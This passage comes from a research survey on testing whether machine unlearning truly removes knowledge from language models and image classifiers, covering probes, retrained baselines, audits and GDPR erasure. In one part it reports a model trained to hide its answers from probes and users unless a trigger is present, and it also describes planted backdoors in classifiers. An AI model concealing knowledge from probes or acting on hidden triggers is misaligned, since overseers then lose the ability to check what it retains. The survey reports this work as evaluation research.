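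Unlearning produced very different results in a separate experiment on WMDP questions. The original Gemma model also scored 0.85, but after RMU it scored 0.39, compared with 0.35 for questions it had never known. Only 8% of the original advantage remained, $(0.39-0.35)/(0.85-0.35)$, although the 95% confidence interval for the 0.39 score runs from 0.30 to 0.49, and the upper end would leave 28%.

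Other models gave similar but less complete results. On biology questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and 0.38 after NPO, while Zephyr-7B fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO. Dingeto concludes that PIR can distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't.

### Why the tests disagree about RMU

Dingeto's finding seems to contradict Łucki and colleagues, who restored most of Zephyr-7B's biology score after RMU with a little fine-tuning. Much of the conflict comes from the definition of erasure. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if further training would.

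Both results can be true of the same model. RMU's noise in the hidden states may keep a probe from finding the right answer. The weights that store the knowledge may be mostly intact, and a little training can stop the noise. None of these studies fine-tuned an RMU model on unrelated text and then ran PIR again, which would test this explanation. If the score returned to its original level, that would show that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

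RMU may not always meet Dingeto's definition, since Proud and Fram could still get the right answers after RMU by ranking yes/no responses.

The definition doesn't explain the conflict with Reisizadeh and colleagues, because their decoder also reads hidden states and leaves the model unchanged. Here the likeliest reason is that the instruments look for different things:

| Study | What the probe has to identify | Result after RMU | Comparison |
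|---|---|---|---|
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | The answer, in words | More than the model's own answers revealed | No model that never learned the content |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether a question is in the forget set | 0.08 bits of residual knowledge | 0.002 bits in a retrained model |
| Rupa and Andy | Whether a text is memorized | 0.857 | 0.929 before unlearning |
| Dingeto | Which option is correct | 0.39 | 0.35 on questions the model never knew |

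Rupa and Andy's result adds little to the dispute, because their two scores correspond to 12 and 13 correct out of 14, and RMU had hardly reduced the model's ability to recite the texts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that a text-generating decoder can find what linear probes miss, though their decoder is also a linear map, from hidden states to a score for every word in the vocabulary. It differs from the other probes mainly in that it is trained on many forget-set answers and reads the hidden states at the positions where the answer is being written. Either the training taught the decoder some answers, or the knowledge is easier to find at those positions. Running the decoder and PIR on the same RMU model, and on a model that never learned the material, would help decide between these explanations.

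The choice of layer may also matter. Goel and colleagues measured residual knowledge at the final hidden layer, while the decoder found answers in earlier ones. Dingeto partly tested this by searching all layers of the RMU model, and the best result was not clearly better than with shuffled labels ($p=0.086$). But none of these researchers changed which layer RMU edits and then repeated the probe. That could matter because RMU sends noise through most of the network when it edits an early layer, but leaves most of the network untouched when it edits a late one.

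Side effects of unlearning could lower PIR's score more than forgetting alone would. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, the score also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. Some of the drop on cybersecurity may therefore reflect general disruption. PIR can't separate disruption from forgetting, because it only works when the hidden states are intact. A fair control would be a model damaged to the same extent by an edit aimed at something else.

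### Objections to probes

A probe could learn the answers during its own training and so measure what the tester taught it. This is a serious problem for a decoder with millions of weights, but much less so for PIR. Dingeto needed only ten questions to find a direction that picked out hidden answers with an accuracy of 0.82, and ten questions can't teach a probe the answers to hundreds of others. A version that found the direction without using any correct answers did almost as well as the usual one, scoring 0.812 on MMLU compared with 0.825.

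Another objection is that information in a hidden state may not affect what the model does. Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe used from one layer of Pythia-70M, and the corrected score at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the licenses, with each token at most 11% less likely than before. The probe had found a sign of memorization that the model hardly used when reciting.

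Dingeto's direction has more influence on the model. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the direction can affect the answer, but Dingeto couldn't show that the model needs it.

Information that a model retains but doesn't use is harmless if people can only chat with the model. But anyone who can download the weights can train a probe to read it.

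A retrained model may also score above chance, as the airplane example shows. Testers can therefore retrain several models and check whether the unlearned model's score falls within their range, since a single retrained model could score unusually high or low. For a large language model, testers can avoid retraining by using questions the model never knew, but this is a weaker test. Those questions may be harder or more obscure than the forgotten ones, so even a model that had never learned the forgotten content might score higher on the forgotten questions.

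The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a developer can train a model to defeat the probe. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma to hide its answers from both PIR and the user unless a trigger was present. Without the trigger, PIR scored 0.34, compared with 0.31 for unknown questions, and more powerful probes did no better. The model still answered 71% of the questions correctly with the trigger, but only 11% without it. The lower figure is far below chance, which revealed that the model was hiding answers.

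Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M against their own probe, and a new probe then misclassified every held-out text. Reversing the new probe's predictions would raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%, so the 0% score doesn't show that the content was erased. They recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. Random guessing also scores above 50% under this rule, averaging about 66% for seven pairs of texts, so testers need to compare the result with scores from shuffled labels.

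The training had also affected only the last token of each text. A new probe that averaged the hidden states over all tokens reached 91–96% in the middle layers. Testers should therefore use kinds of probe that the developer didn't train against, and try several layers and positions. Detecting the content on a fair test is good evidence that it is there, but failing to detect it doesn't show that it is gone, because no set of probes can cover every place it might be.

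### Why output scores cannot establish forgetting

Testing only the output has a more basic limit. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have perfect outputs and still contain everything the original model had in its hidden layer.

Take the original model, with features $h_f(x)$ for input $x$, and a retrained model with features $h_g(x)$ and output weights $W_g$. Now build a third model that computes both sets of features side by side but gives the original ones a weight of zero:

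$$\begin{pmatrix}W_g & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{pmatrix}=W_g\,h_g(x).$$

The third model gives the same output as the retrained model for every input, so it gets the same score on any test that uses only outputs, including multiple-choice accuracy, written answers and membership inference. But a probe on its hidden layer can recover anything a probe could recover from the original model.

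An image classifier provides an even simpler example. If a developer deletes its output for "airplane" and leaves the rest of the network alone, accuracy on airplanes falls to zero, but every hidden feature stays the same.

Yong and colleagues had already proved a similar result by adding to the hidden states a fixed vector that the output weights ignore. Reisizadeh and colleagues limit how much information about a fact can reach the output. Suppose the fact changes the hidden state along one direction $v$, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much the output layer responds to that direction. The information about the fact in the output is then at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance that the fact causes along $v$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output contains no information about the fact, however much the hidden state contains.

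The proof shows that this can happen, but not that NPO or RMU does it. Reisizadeh and colleagues' example may have a different explanation. They decoded "2005" three layers before the end, and the last layers may have overwritten the year before it reached the output weights.

Output tests can still be useful. Someone who can only send prompts to the third model can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the retrained model. For that person, matching outputs on every input would be enough, though a real test covers only a tiny share of possible inputs. The hidden features become a danger when someone can read the hidden states or train the model further.

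A probe can't prove forgetting either, because a developer could store the features in a form that the probe doesn't detect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that proof has to come from how the model was computed. They built simple classifiers whose features are fixed in advance and whose remaining weights depend on the data only through sums and a few recorded choices. To delete a record, they subtract it from the sums and recheck the choices that might change. The result matched full retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests they tested. However, this approach reduces accuracy, and the version with entirely hand-designed features classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

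### Do internal traces predict relearning?

In Yong and colleagues' results, higher probe accuracy did not reliably mean faster relearning, as it should if a probe detects knowledge that a little training can bring back. SSD and POUR-D had the same probe accuracy, but POUR-D relearned the class in about half as many epochs. Amnesiac had a higher probe accuracy than either and did not relearn the class within the time allowed.

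Scrub relearned fastest despite passing the probe test, but by then its accuracy on every other class had fallen to zero. A model that labels every image an airplane will recognize at least 90% of airplanes, so Scrub's fast relearning isn't evidence of memory. SSD and POUR-D kept 77–83% accuracy on the other classes, and their savings were roughly 35% and 65% compared with the retrained models that succeeded.

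Goel and colleagues found a clearer link in language models. They fine-tuned unlearned models on a few harmless examples and compared the success of this attack with their estimates of residual knowledge. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference score. But the unlearning methods differed in many ways besides how much residual knowledge they left, so the correlation doesn't show that this knowledge made the attack work.

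Changing the traces directly is a better test. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this with PARS, a version of NPO that also trains the model to make decoders fail. They then trained the NPO and PARS models for 75 steps on part of the forget set. On MUSE, verbatim memorization rose from 0.3 to 41.5 with NPO but only from 0.9 to 26.8 with PARS. On TOFU, both methods ended at 20.4, although PARS had started lower.

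The paper also overstates PARS's advantage over SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. It reports that PARS reduced verbatim memorization after relearning by 61% and knowledge memorization by 19%, but the scores in its results table give reductions of 35% and 10%. Weakening the traces seems to have moderately slowed relearning on one benchmark.

The most direct link comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give any image with a certain mark the label an attacker wants. The attacker plants it by adding doctored images to the training data. The researchers assumed that the developer had found only 10% of these images. After retraining without those images, the backdoor still worked 76–100% of the time, because the other 90% remained in the data.

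Editing the last layer reduced the attack's success to 1.5–7.8%, much lower than retraining did, but probes still found the mark in earlier layers, and the backdoor came back after one to ten training steps. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 doctored images was enough to restore it. The same step left the attack's success near zero in a model that had never had the backdoor, so the eight doctored images can't have taught it to the edited model from scratch. The probe had found something that the edited model could quickly use again.

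## Comparing with a model that never learned the content

Most of the tests described so far need a reference level, because a model can do well on content it never learned. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made them forget half the training images from one class. Models retrained without those images still labeled 90.5% of them correctly, because they had learned the class from the other half. Models that had undergone gradient ascent labeled only 38.6% correctly. A tester who aimed for zero accuracy on the forgotten images would prefer gradient ascent to retraining, although gradient ascent also lowered accuracy on new images from 94.8% to 86.0%.

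When a model retrained without the forget set takes a multiple-choice test, part of its score comes from guessing, which a tester can calculate. The rest comes from retained facts that point to the answer and from general ability, such as spotting an implausible option. Both depend on the model and its training data, so the tester has to measure them. Subtracting this score from the unlearned model's score removes all three contributions and leaves the influence of the forget set, plus random variation.

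### A statistical definition

The usual formal definition compares two procedures, one that trains and then unlearns, and one that trains without the forget set. In the form given by Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, unlearning satisfies the definition with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in S]+\delta.$$

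Here $U$ is the unlearned model, $R$ is the retrained one, and $S$ is the set of models that a yes/no test flags. No test may flag unlearned models much more or much less often than retrained ones. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two rates, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference.

Suppose a test flags 1% of retrained models and $\delta$ is zero. The test can then flag at most 1.1% of unlearned models if $\varepsilon=0.1$, and 2.7% if $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=5$ the limit is 148%, which doesn't constrain this test because it is above 100%.

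The probabilities cover the random choices made during training and unlearning, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The definition therefore describes a procedure, and we can't determine $\varepsilon$ from a single model. If the definition holds for the weights, it also holds for anything computed from them, including probes and relearning tests, but if it holds only for the outputs, a model could still keep all of the content in its hidden layers.

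The definition doesn't require the unlearned model to be useful. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' version lets $R$ come from any reference procedure that uses only the retain set, so a method that replaced every model's weights with random ones would satisfy it perfectly. A claim of unlearning therefore also needs a test of what the model can still do.

### Retrained models differ too

Models retrained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) get different scores, so the gap between an unlearned model and one retrained model may be no larger than the gap between two retrained models.

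In the earlier example with 200 questions, the unlearned model scored 34% and the retrained model 31%. Suppose the tester retrains four more times and gets 29%, 30%, 32% and 34%. The five retrained models average 31.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so another retrained model could easily have scored 34%. If all five had scored between 30.5% and 31.5%, the unlearned model's 34% would be strong evidence that some of the content remained.

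Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect a good method's probe score to land inside the band of scores from several retrained models. A small band makes this expectation too strict. If unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model would be just another draw from the same distribution, and with $k$ retrained models it would fall outside their range with probability

$$\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

That is one time in three with five retrained models, and it takes 39 to bring the figure down to 5%.

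The model that goes into unlearning is also a random draw, and it often matters more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 seeds per setting and applied unlearning to each one ten times. Researchers commonly run an unlearning method several times from a single trained model. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

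$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

so extra unlearning runs reduce only the second term. For a method called UNSIR, the two variances averaged 38.6 and 22.9 for accuracy on the forgotten class. Ten unlearning runs from one trained model would give a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, and one run from each of ten trained models would give about 2.5.

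The method SSD involves no random choices, so repeating it from the same trained model gives the same score every time. Across different trained models, however, its forget-set accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points. The retrained models usually varied less than the unlearned ones.

*SUPREME* (2026), which evaluates unlearning in image classifiers, reports even larger swings when the forget set is a random sample of images. With SSD on one type of network, accuracy on the forget set averaged 55 points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 38 points over ten seeds. Each seed also drew a different forget set, which probably accounts for some of the spread. A researcher who ran only one seed could have found a near match to the retrained model, a badly damaged model, or almost any result in between.

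### A membership test that rejected correct deletion

Researchers can also use a retrained model to check the test itself. Gulati and Wunder (2026) did this with membership inference in *Deletion You Can Check*. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The second run is a correct deletion with respect to fine-tuning because it never used those 200 texts.

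They compared each model's loss on the 200 deleted texts with its loss on texts it had never been fine-tuned on. To adjust for how hard each text is to predict, they divided the model's loss by the original base model's loss on the same text. From these scores they calculated an AUC, the probability that a random deleted text ranks above a random comparison text. The AUC should be near 0.5 after a correct deletion, and they accepted values from 0.45 to 0.55.

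The retrained models scored 0.474 and 0.473 on scientific abstracts from the ArxivMIA benchmark, and 0.122 and 0.257 on book passages from BookMIA. Gulati and Wunder discarded the test because it had rejected a correct deletion.

The comparison texts probably caused the problem. BookMIA divides its passages by whether a model probably saw them in pretraining, and Gulati and Wunder took the deleted texts from one group and the comparison texts from the other. Fine-tuning on 800 passages from the first group probably changed the loss on the rest of that group too. When they replaced the comparison texts with unused passages from the first group, Qwen's score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and tried it on only one of the two models. They would not have caught the problem by checking the base model, because it scored about 0.46 before fine-tuning.

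### Measuring change when nothing is deleted

Gulati and Wunder also asked how much a model's loss on the forget set changes for ordinary reasons. They expressed each change as a share of the change that retraining produces:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{retrained}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on the deleted texts. A shift of 0 means no movement and 1 means as much as retraining.

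| What they did to the model | Shift on ArxivMIA | Shift on BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the fine-tuning on all 1,000 texts with new random choices | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Trained the original further on 200 new texts | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained without the deleted texts, then trained on the 200 new ones | 0.911 | 0.947 |

In the second row, an ordinary update that deleted nothing produced up to 13% of the movement that retraining did, so a developer who reported a 10% shift would not have demonstrated any forgetting. The last row shows that the reference also moves, so a developer who keeps updating a model should give the retrained model the same updates before comparing them.

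An unlearned model had to meet three criteria in the same run:

- an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55;
- a shift of at least 0.5 on the deleted texts and no more than 0.2 in either direction on the retained ones;
- an increase of at most 10% in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on both retained and new texts.

Retraining met all three in every run on the ArxivMIA texts with Llama. No tested version of gradient difference, NPO with a retain term or Scrub did so in any run. Gradient difference shows the difficulty most clearly, because weak settings moved the loss too little and strong ones damaged the model. Four of its seven stronger settings would have passed a test of membership alone, since their average AUC was inside the accepted range, but they multiplied perplexity on the retained texts by between 13 and 49 million.

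Averaging the runs would have hidden another failure, which matters because a developer would release a single model. One setting met the second and third criteria on average over three runs, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

The thresholds are judgment calls, and sampling error makes the first one slightly too strict. With 200 deleted and 300 comparison texts, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.026, so a perfect method would miss the range about one time in seventeen. Sampling error can't explain why every method failed, but each method had at most 100 training updates and both models were small, so better settings may exist.

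### Thresholds that a retrained model could not meet

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran the same kind of check on their own criteria, and most of the criteria failed. They taught nine small language models from five families a few invented facts, four to be forgotten and four to be retained, and repeated this with five seeds, giving 45 cases. In each case, the retrained model went through the same training without the four facts to be forgotten. They then used various methods to produce 820 unlearned models.

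One common criterion for forgetting is how closely a model matches the retrained model on the wordings used in training. Models that did well by this measure still retained the facts they were meant to forget. On reworded versions of those facts, their loss was 2.82 nats (natural-log units) below the level for a fact never learned, which makes the answers about 17 times more likely.

Yang and Yeung's first standard had three requirements. The model had to pass a screen for leftover knowledge, have a loss of at most 0.5 on the retained facts, and complete a "round trip", in which relearning the forgotten facts brought its predictions back to within 0.5 of the original model's. Only 3 of the 820 models met all three, which looks damning for unlearning methods.

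But the standard required unlearned models to do better than the models they were supposed to resemble. The retrained model met all three requirements in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned the retained facts and unlearned nothing, met the 0.5 limit on those facts in only 4 cases. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cases, because the extra training changed its other predictions.

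The screen for leftover knowledge survived. It measures how far a model's loss on each fact has moved from the base model's:

$$\Delta(x)=L_{\text{unlearned}}(x)-L_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The screen does this for the forgotten facts and for similar invented facts that no model was trained on, using new wordings for both. If the forgotten facts rank significantly lower, the model still retains some information about them. On wordings kept back for a final check, the screen rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained model in 44.

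An earlier version of the screen couldn't have rejected any model. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, there are only $\binom{8}{4}=70$ ways to rank the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/70\approx 0.014$. Each case had up to 20 unlearned models, and correcting for multiple tests required a p-value of $0.05/20=0.0025$, so all 820 models passed. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 possible rankings, and the screen rejected 498 models. Adding these facts takes almost no extra work, since nobody has to train on them.

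Passing the screen is still weak evidence of forgetting. Only 28% of the models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as one retrained model is to another. Yang and Yeung also built a fake unlearned model by subtracting a fixed amount from the original model's scores for the answers to be forgotten, which leaves the knowledge intact. This fake passed the screen in 28 cases. It still passed a fuller set of output tests, with limits based on the retrained model, in 12.

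Those limits are easier to meet when the retrained models vary more, because Yang and Yeung set them by how much those models differed from one another. That difference ranged from 0.82 nats in one family to 2.92 in another. Of the 38 unlearned models that met the revised standard, 29 came from the family with the most variation. With the smallest tolerance applied to every family, only 4 passed. Testers need enough retrained models to know whether the variation is real, and Yang and Yeung had three per family.

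### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

A developer can claim that a method has a small $\varepsilon$, and an auditor can try to prove the claim wrong. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' July 2026 audit does this by having the auditor guess what was deleted:

1. Divide some of the data into batches and pick half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set plus the chosen half, then unlearn that half. The model has never seen the other half.
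3. Using only the unlearned model, guess which batches it learned and then unlearned, and which it never saw. The auditor may skip uncertain batches, but must make equal numbers of both guesses.
4. Repeat with new random choices and average the number of correct guesses.
5. For each possible $\varepsilon$, calculate the highest chance of guessing so well. Reject every value for which that chance is below 5%. The largest rejected value is the lower bound.

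If unlearning were perfect, the auditor's choice of half would not affect how the model was likely to turn out, so half the guesses would be right. More accurate guesses mean a larger $\varepsilon$.

The calculation involves a factor of two. Each unlearned model is within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the retrained one, so two models that unlearned different halves can differ by up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$. With only two batches and $\delta=0$, the auditor can therefore be right with probability at most

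$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}.$$

If the auditor is right in 90 runs out of 100, the true success rate is at least about 84%, with 95% confidence, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\tfrac12\ln(0.84/0.16)\approx 0.8$. Even if all 100 guesses were correct, the test would only show that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.7. Using more batches raises the largest lower bound the test can establish.

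With 4,500 individual images from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the lower bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set, 81.5 for training on the retain set alone, and 142.5 for a method based on second derivatives of the loss. That last method has a proven guarantee for simpler models, but the proof requires a convex loss, one with a single valley, and a neural network's loss isn't convex.

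The bound of 142.5 on $\varepsilon$ covers the whole set of deleted images at once, so many small leaks can add up to it without revealing much about any one image. By a rough calculation, an auditor who made 3,000 guesses would reach the bound by getting a little over 70% of them right.

Low bounds are harder to interpret. A method that adds carefully chosen noise during unlearning got a bound near zero even with a formal guarantee as loose as $\varepsilon=100{,}000$. The method may forget far better than its guarantee requires, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains. On two simple problems with a certified $\varepsilon$ of 100, the same audit gave bounds of about 1 and 11, so it can fall well short of the certified figure. Gradient ascent also got only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare, compared with 79.5 on the images, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence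 for another.

The main theorem assumes $\delta=0$. Most formal guarantees allow a small positive $\delta$, and a high bound would not strictly disprove those.

### Slightly altered inputs

An unlearned model may match a retrained one on the exact images it was told to forget and differ on near copies. Hsu and colleagues measure this with a ratio. For a forgotten image $x$ with label $y$, they add small random changes of size up to $\tau$ and compare how often each model still gives the right label:

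$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model labels } x' \text{ as } y]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model labels } x' \text{ as } y]}.$$

If the unlearned model is right on 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model on 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still retains some information about the image. At 1, the two models recognize the copies equally often. Below 1, the unlearned model does worse than a model that was never trained on the image, which points to excessive forgetting.

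On CIFAR-10, training only on the retain set left the ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent and SSD pushed it below 1, even on unchanged images. In a smaller experiment, a method called NTK came close to the retrained model on ordinary accuracy, but its ratio stayed above 1, which revealed a difference that the standard scores had not shown.

Equal success rates are enough for the ratio to equal 1, even if the two models succeed on different copies. This contradicts Hsu and colleagues' claim that the ratio can equal 1 only if the models are identical. Their summary score also averages the ratio over all forgotten images, so ratios of 2 and 0 would average to 1.

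Random variation can push this average above 1 even when no knowledge is left over. Suppose two retrained models recognize copies of one image 90% and 60% of the time, and copies of another 60% and 90%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08. Hsu and colleagues left the retrained model out of their graphs because its ratio to itself is exactly 1. The ratio between two retrained models would have shown how far above 1 a score has to be to suggest leftover knowledge.

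### Is a retrained model the right standard?

Retraining a frontier model is expensive, and the developer may no longer have the original training setup. *Position* (2026), which criticizes loose use of the term "machine unlearning" for language models, accepts both objections but denies that they change the goal. A developer without a retrained model should justify a substitute or make a smaller claim, such as that the model does not disclose the content. Gulati and Wunder add that an evaluator needs only enough retraining runs to validate the test, and can then use it on many cheaper deletions.

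*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic challenge. Developers train language models in stages, and two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues prove that an unlearning method that ignores this history can't bring both models close to the same retrained model.

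Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage penalizes movement away from the previous weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set. After enough steps $t$, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert P\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

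Here $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the models' weights before unlearning, and $P$ keeps only the part of it that affects predictions on the forget set. The number of test inputs, $m$, must be at least the size of the forget set. $\sigma$ measures how strongly those inputs respond to the part that $P$ keeps, and $\rho$ is a positive growth rate. The gap grows exponentially, so eventually at most one of the models can be near any given target.

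The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, which excludes any method with a retain term. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods with formal guarantees and those that prepare for deletion during training. The theorem applies only after enough steps, so it doesn't rule out a good stopping point early on. In the theorem's setting, gradient ascent eventually drives even a single model away from any fixed target, unless the model fits the forget set perfectly at the start.

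It also assumes that both histories share one retrained model as their target. If the order of training matters, a developer who knows it could retrain in the same order, giving each model its own target. The two models would still diverge in the long run, but a difference between them after a few steps would no longer prove that either had failed to match its target.

In the experiments, the order mattered early too. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in four different orders, then had them unlearn the dataset that taught refusals. With NPO on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on math problems rose by 3.5 percentage points for one order and fell by 23.5 for another. Unlearning was nearly always slowest right after the model had learned the material. These results compare the models with one another, not with a retrained model. Still,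 a method that works on one model may fail on another trained on the same data in a different order.

A retrained model may also be able to deduce the forgotten fact, as in the Lisbon example. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung found that the retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers was about 0.5–2, compared with about 8 for new questions that no model had learned. The retrained model had learned what such answers look like from the other fictional authors in the dataset. When they used the new questions as the reference, their screen rejected every unlearned model, since none could reach a loss that high without forgetting far more than retraining would.

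Developers can estimate, without retraining, how well a model could infer a forgotten fact from the facts it retains. Yang and Yeung put the retained supporting facts in the base model's prompt, measured its loss on the fact to be forgotten, and subtracted the original model's loss on that fact. A result near zero means the base model can infer the fact from the supporting facts. In controlled tests, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the figure from retraining.

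If a model can deduce the answer from other knowledge, a developer worried about weapons would have to aim for performance below the retrained model's and accept losing some legitimate knowledge.

### Substitutes for a retrained model

| Substitute | What it provides | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model on invented facts | A base model that certainly never learned them | Such facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining |
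| Planting invented texts in the main training run and holding similar ones back | A reference level for the real model | Covers only the planted texts, and the developer has to plan ahead |
| Repeating only the fine-tuning | A true retrained model for content added at that stage | Can't test for anything learned in pretraining |
| Retraining a small model from scratch | Several retrained models at an affordable price | Large models may store and infer more |
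| Asking about facts the model never learned | A reference level with no retraining | Sets the wrong level if the retained data imply the forgotten facts |

Planted texts are the best option for a model too large to retrain. A developer could invent 200 people, choose 100 of them at random, and include only those in the training data. After making the model unlearn those 100, the developer would ask it the same questions about both groups. Because the split was random, the answers for one group should be no easier to guess than for the other, so a difference in results larger than chance would show that unlearning had removed too little or too much.

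The planted people would still differ from a real person who appears in twenty articles in several languages and whose relatives have articles of their own. The developer could plant some people more often and in more varied wording to see whether they are harder to forget, but an invented life would lack a public figure's connections to thousands of other facts in the training data.

Fine-tuning is quick to repeat, so developers have little excuse to skip this step if the model learned the content during fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in about ten minutes. At that rate, a tester could produce the 39 retrained models mentioned above in under seven hours.

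## Which evidence supports which claim of forgetting

A developer who says a model has forgotten something could mean at least six things. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the access needed to check it can range from a chat window to the developer's whole training setup.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Result that would refute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't say it in ordinary use | Direct questions and opening lines, with many samples | The content appears in an answer | Questions only |
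| Nobody can get the model to say it by asking | Rewordings, translations, hints and optimized prompts | The model produces specific content that the prompt didn't supply | Questions, plus the weights for most optimized prompts |
| The model doesn't recognize it | Forced choice, yes/no ranking and text likelihood, including formats not used in unlearning | A score above that of a model that never learned it | Questions for forced choice, token probabilities for ranking |
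| The model relearns it no faster than a fresh learner | The same training for both models, and training on other forgotten facts | Larger gains than the fresh learner's, or the return of facts absent from the training data | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Its internal states don't reveal it | Several kinds of probe at several layers | Scores above the range for retrained models | Weights |
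| It is indistinguishable from a retrained model | All of the above, plus a membership test for each text | Any test that separates the two kinds of model more often than the claim allows | Weights, the forget set and the means to repeat the training |

One clear counterexample can refute a claim of forgetting, but passing a test supports the claim only for the prompts, probes and training runs that the tester tried. The developer should therefore list them.

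Whether a model passes a test of forgetting can depend on the language of the questions. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck made Llama 3 forget some of TOFU's invented authors in English, then tested it on translated questions. The model passed TOFU's statistical test for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi written in its own script. When they ran the unlearning in Hindi instead, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages. Bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations, so bad translation is an unlikely explanation.

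These results come from one unlearning method. Failing TOFU's test shows only that the model differs from a retrained one, not that a Hindi speaker could get the authors' details out of it. Still, testing only in English would not have justified a claim about other languages. Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of testing: the original questions, then the same content in other wordings, languages or media, and finally deliberate attacks. They add that passing all three would not certify deletion.

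### Why the claims do not form a ladder

It is tempting to rank the six claims from weak to strong and assume that a model that meets a strong one also meets the weaker ones. Several results already described contradict this:

- The geography models refused every question but usually recognized the right answer.
- A Llama 3 model unlearned with RMU scored close to chance on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, but 16% of its written responses implied the correct answer.
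- An image classifier unlearned with Amnesiac revealed the forgotten class to a probe much more clearly than retrained models did, but it didn't relearn the class in any of three runs.
- A model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained model while its hidden layer contains everything the original model's did.

The top claim on the ladder, that a model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted documents, also doesn't imply that the model won't state what they contained. Even a retrained model may still answer that the woman in the earlier example was born in Lisbon, because it can deduce this from documents about her husband. Matching a retrained model means that the deleted documents no longer make a difference, whereas "the model doesn't say it" is a claim about the answer, whatever its source. Which claim matters depends on why someone wanted the content removed.

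### Personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), gives people a right to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". The right applies only in certain cases, such as when the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, or when the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains (Agencia Tributaria, Spain's tax agency, *Right of deletion*). Exceptions include freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims (Data Protection Commission, Ireland's regulator, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*).

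Article 17 doesn't specify how to tell whether a model has erased something. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad point out in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, that lawmakers wrote deletion rules with databases in mind, where erasing a person's data means removing a row.

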